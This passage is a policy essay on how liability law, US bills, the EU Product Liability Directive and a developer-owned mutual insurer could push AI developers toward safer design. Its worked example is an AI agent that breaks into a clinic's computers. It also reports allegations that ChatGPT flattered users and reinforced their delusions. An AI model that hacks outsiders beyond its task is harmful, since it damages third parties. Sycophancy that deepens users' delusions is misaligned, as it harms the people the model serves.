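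California law favors claimants more. They can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Judge Learned Hand's ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) rejected a defence that makers often raise, that nobody else in the industry used the safer design either. In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing. Other tugs on the route heard storm warnings on the radio and took shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Tug companies generally didn't supply them, but Hand held the owner responsible anyway, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

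He also noted that a suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. If the storm had struck before such radios existed, the owner would have had nothing to install. *The T.J. Hooper* therefore helps claimants when an industry ignores a safer technology that works, but not when the technology does not yet exist. Even when it does exist, Trout observes, courts judging carelessness mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry, so a developer that does what its rivals do will often avoid liability.

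### The same break-in before and after a discovery

Suppose an AI agent working for a retailer breaks into a clinic's computers and causes $5 million of damage. In June 2027 a university publishes a training method that prevents 90% of such break-ins, and a second laboratory reproduces the result. The developer's agents cause $50 million of damage a year, so the method would prevent $45 million. Using the method would cost the developer $10 million a year.

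| Developer sells the agent | Break-in | The clinic's claim that the design was defective |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | April 2027 | Weak, because the clinic can't point to a feasible safer design |
| March 2027 | April 2028 | Uncertain, because the safer design appeared after the sale |
| March 2028 | April 2028 | Strong, because the developer left out a known and affordable method |

The second row matters more for AI than for most products because a developer usually runs its model on its own computers and can update it at any time, while a product like a toaster is rarely changed after it leaves the factory. The clinic would argue that the developer was in effect supplying the agent again every day, or was careless not to update it. American courts have not yet settled this.

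If the method cost $100 million a year instead of $10 million, the developer could reasonably refuse to use it to prevent $45 million of damage. If researchers later brought the cost below $45 million, the developer would then have a duty to use the method, even if it worked no better than before.

The clinic must also show that the method would probably have prevented this particular break-in. It can easily show this if the method stops 90% of such break-ins. If the method stops only 40%, the clinic would probably lose, and so would every other victim, even though the method would have protected 40% of them. Anthropic's first filters would do well by this standard, since they stopped about 95% of the test jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked.

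The clinic can apply the test to a language model by comparing two complete versions of it, one with the method and one without. An expert could give both versions the same 10,000 tasks. Developers may object that the test doesn't suit language models because, as National Law Review notes, nobody can trace a harmful answer to a particular piece of programming, but the comparison doesn't require that. The expert would need access to the model, and a single clinic might struggle to pay for the work.

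### Whether a chatbot is a product

Much depends on whether courts treat AI as a product or a service. If a chatbot is a product, it falls under a well-developed and, in some people's view, highly punitive body of law, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). That law includes strict liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. People injured by a service generally have to prove that the provider was careless.

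The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that software is not a tangible good and so can't be a defective product, but in May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

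Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as an explicit rejection of the argument that software can never be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The judge allowed claims about defects in the app, as distinct from the ideas expressed in its conversations. At that stage the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties settled before she had to prove them. The ruling therefore makes such cases easier to bring but gives little guidance on how to win them.

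Many more cases are pending. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combines twelve suits against OpenAI. According to National Law Review, the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without properly testing the effects of its "sycophantic design". The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges a design defect under both strict liability and negligence, so the negligence claim could survive even if the court decided that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

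OpenAI argued in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It has also argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, its developer would probably also say it couldn't have known what the terrorist planned. That defense would be weaker if the developer's own tests had measured that risk.

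Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June (Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Texas has sued separately under its consumer protection laws, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A state using such laws can avoid the argument over what counts as a product. But if a state's complaint is that a company exaggerated its product's safety, the cheapest way for the company to comply is to make weaker safety claims.

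### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would settle whether AI systems are products by declaring that they are. A claimant alleging careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative existed when the developer sold or distributed the system, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill's definition of "design" covers the choice of training data, testing, and unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the model, so a claimant could argue that a developer should have filtered its data or tested more carefully.

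The bill also contains a separate claim for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", under which the developer would be liable even after taking all possible care. The requirement to show an alternative design refers only to the claim about careless design, so it is unclear whether claimants would also have to show one under this stricter claim. This would matter a great deal in the many cases where nobody knows a safer way to build the model.

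The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025) would let states keep stronger protections and would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm happened before it became law. A developer could then owe damages for a model it had released years earlier. That might be fair to victims, but it could not influence a design that was already finished. PolicyRisk still lists the bill as introduced (*AI LEAD Act*).

Newer proposals respond to the break-ins of July 2026, whose victims were not customers. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty on companies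 to design safe AI products, with a role for federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). None of these proposals is law, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product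 is defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Companies have a defence if the defect was impossible to discover with existing scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't use this defence just because it hadn't read the research. For software that the developer still controls, later discoveries count too. In the middle row of the clinic example, a developer that could still update its agent would have trouble arguing that only what was known in March 2027 mattered.

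The defence applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published evidence that their agents may attack outsiders, so a developer can no longer use the defence for that risk, even though nobody has a reliable way to remove it. A claimant would still have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect a safer product, and under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Still, European developers could owe damages in cases that an American claimant would lose for lack of an alternative design.

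However, only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used only for work. Neither Hugging Face nor the clinic could have used it to recover the cost of the break-in, though a patient could sue over an injury that the break-in caused.

### The incentive not to look

If a company is liable only when it leaves out a known safer design, finding one can cost it money, because it must then pay to use the design or face liability. Suppose a product causes $400 million of harm a year, and a $10 million research project would have a 50% chance of finding a design that prevents 90% of the harm and costs $100 million a year to use. If nobody else is looking for that design, the company can avoid both the added costs and the liability by not doing the research.

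| Company is liable for | Expected cost without the research | Expected cost with the research |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that a known safer design would have prevented | $0 | $60 million |
| All the harm its product causes | $400 million | $280 million |

Under the first rule, the company pays nothing as long as it doesn't do the research. If it does, it pays $10 million for the project and has a 50% chance of having to adopt the $100 million design. Yet the research would be worth $120 million to society in the first year, and under the second rule the company would save the same amount by doing it.

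Evidence that a company tested for dangers can also hurt it in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision. The jury had heard about Ford's own crash tests, which exposed the weakness of the fuel tank, and about improvements that would have cost around $15 a car. The ruling might lead companies to fix the flaws they find, or to avoid testing for them.

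The incentive is weaker in practice than in the table, because academics or rivals may find the design anyway, customers may pay for it, and AI developers publish embarrassing results. The incentive is strongest for exploratory research, where a company that stays out of a field can be fairly confident that nobody else will soon produce an answer.

### Ways to make looking worthwhile

Strict liability for all the harm a product causes is the most direct remedy, as the second row of the table suggests. It would be hard on developers of useful products whose harms nobody can yet prevent, and some would withdraw those products. A legislature could limit strict liability to the most dangerous activities, such as running agents that can break into other people's computers.

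Courts can also reject ignorance as an excuse. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Under the AI LEAD Act's definition of design, a developer that never ran a standard test could likewise have failed to take reasonable care. This approach works for tests that experts already know how to run, but not for exploratory projects, because no expert witness could say what they would have found.

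Paying outsiders to do that kind of work would help more. Once a university or public laboratory publishes a safer design, every developer is on notice, including those that chose not to look for one. The government could send the result to each developer, so that none could later dispute when it learned of the method.

Another option is to protect companies that investigate their own products. American federal courts already bar claimants from using a later safety improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to improve it. A 2005 law similarly keeps some hospital reports on medical errors out of court. An AI law could give a developer six months to act on a danger it reported, and bar anyone from using the report to seek punitive damages during that time. Permanent protection would go too far, since a company could report a danger,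 do nothing about it and keep the best evidence from its victims.

### An insurer owned by the developers

Unlike a court, an insurer has to price the risk of an accident before it happens. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, therefore wants to require the few most advanced developers to insure against specified catastrophes. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover, and the policy couldn't exclude disasters such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies nearly always exclude.

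Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance premiums are typically 0.05% to 0.5%. Insurers would probably offer nothing above about $500 million. Large developers could instead insure themselves through a subsidiary, but the proposal forbids this because it would bring in no outside judgement.

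The developers would instead have to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so each member gains when another has fewer accidents. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

A mutual would also have a reason to fund safety research that its members would not fund alone. Suppose five developers each hold a $2 billion policy and each has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. A $30 million project that halved the risk would save each developer an expected $10 million in the first year, too little to justify funding it alone, but it would save the mutual $50 million. Competitors would no longer benefit from the research for free, because they would have paid their share through the mutual.

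Trout expects this money to go to subjects such as controlling untrustworthy agents and testing for dangerous abilities. Insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products, because the expected savings would be too small. In the same example, the mutual expects to pay $100 million a year in claims. The exploratory project costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of success, so even if success prevented every claim, the expected saving would be only $5 million a year. Compulsory insurance would therefore mostly increase incremental research.

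### What the nuclear industry did

This proposal is modeled on the American nuclear power industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). A company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and its INPO inspection results affect its premium. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but according to Trout, it once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

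Insurance alone had not been enough. Another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, already covered the plants' liability to the public before the accident. In 1975 Congress had also made all the operators share the cost of any very large accident, but they still didn't police one another. It is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from the mutual, from fright, or from a regulator that could close a plant.

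NEIL also mainly insures its members' own plants and the income they lose when a plant shuts down. An AI mutual would insure harm to strangers, so its members could save money by defeating claims as well as by preventing accidents.

Pollution insurance provides better evidence for a narrow mandate. In the studies Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce the harm. An insurer facing a few enormous claims has to act before it can learn from its losses.

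### Doubts about insurers as regulators

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They point to cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to tell how risky a particular company is. Insurers have also hired lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach confidential, which protects the customer in court but makes it harder to learn from the breach.

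Trout replies that a government agency would find the risks just as hard to assess, and that even crude premiums help. An insurer can charge more to a company that operates on a larger scale or sells to riskier industries. This would discourage developers from expanding too fast, but two developers of the same size would pay the same premium even if one had a much safer design. Trout also points out that cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that doesn't use certain protections, such as a second check when staff log in. An AI mutual could likewise require a filter or a verified sandbox. It could do this within weeks, without a new regulation, but only once somebody had shown that the method worked.

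Under ordinary negligence law, a mutual might resist better methods. If courts compare each developer with common practice, and the mutual insures every developer, it can limit claims by keeping common practice as it is. Trout acknowledges this danger, in which a whole industry shares the incentive not to look. Carmakers were accused of conspiring to hold back emission controls, and a mutual would give AI developers a regular place to meet, where they could collude in a similar way. Strict liability would remove most of this incentive, because the mutual would pay for accidents however common the unsafe practice was. Giving people from outside the industry seats on its board might also help.

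### Harms beyond the reach of damages

Some victims can't use the courts because they can't show who harmed them. A person who loses money to an AI-written scam may never learn which model wrote it. Other harms are spread thinly over millions of people. Still others appear decades later, as asbestos diseases did, when the company responsible may no longer exist.

Liability and insurance fall short most seriously for the largest disasters. If a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $1 billion a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 2% of the damage. If a disaster killed most people,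 there would be no court to hear the claim.

Preventing smaller disasters should also prevent some of the largest ones, to the extent that they share causes. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strengthening this effect by adding punitive damages to the ordinary ones when an accident could have been far worse. If the $5 million break-in at the clinic had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would pay an extra $100 million. But a jury would have to estimate that chance with almost no evidence. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and here they would be twenty times the ordinary damages.

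The government could instead charge developers a yearly premium for the disasters that no private insurer will cover. Trout likens this premium to a tax on the risk. Developers would pay before anything went wrong, and the money could fund exploratory research that a mutual would turn down. Officials would have to estimate the risk themselves, and a developer with a safer design would pay less only if it could convince them that the design worked.
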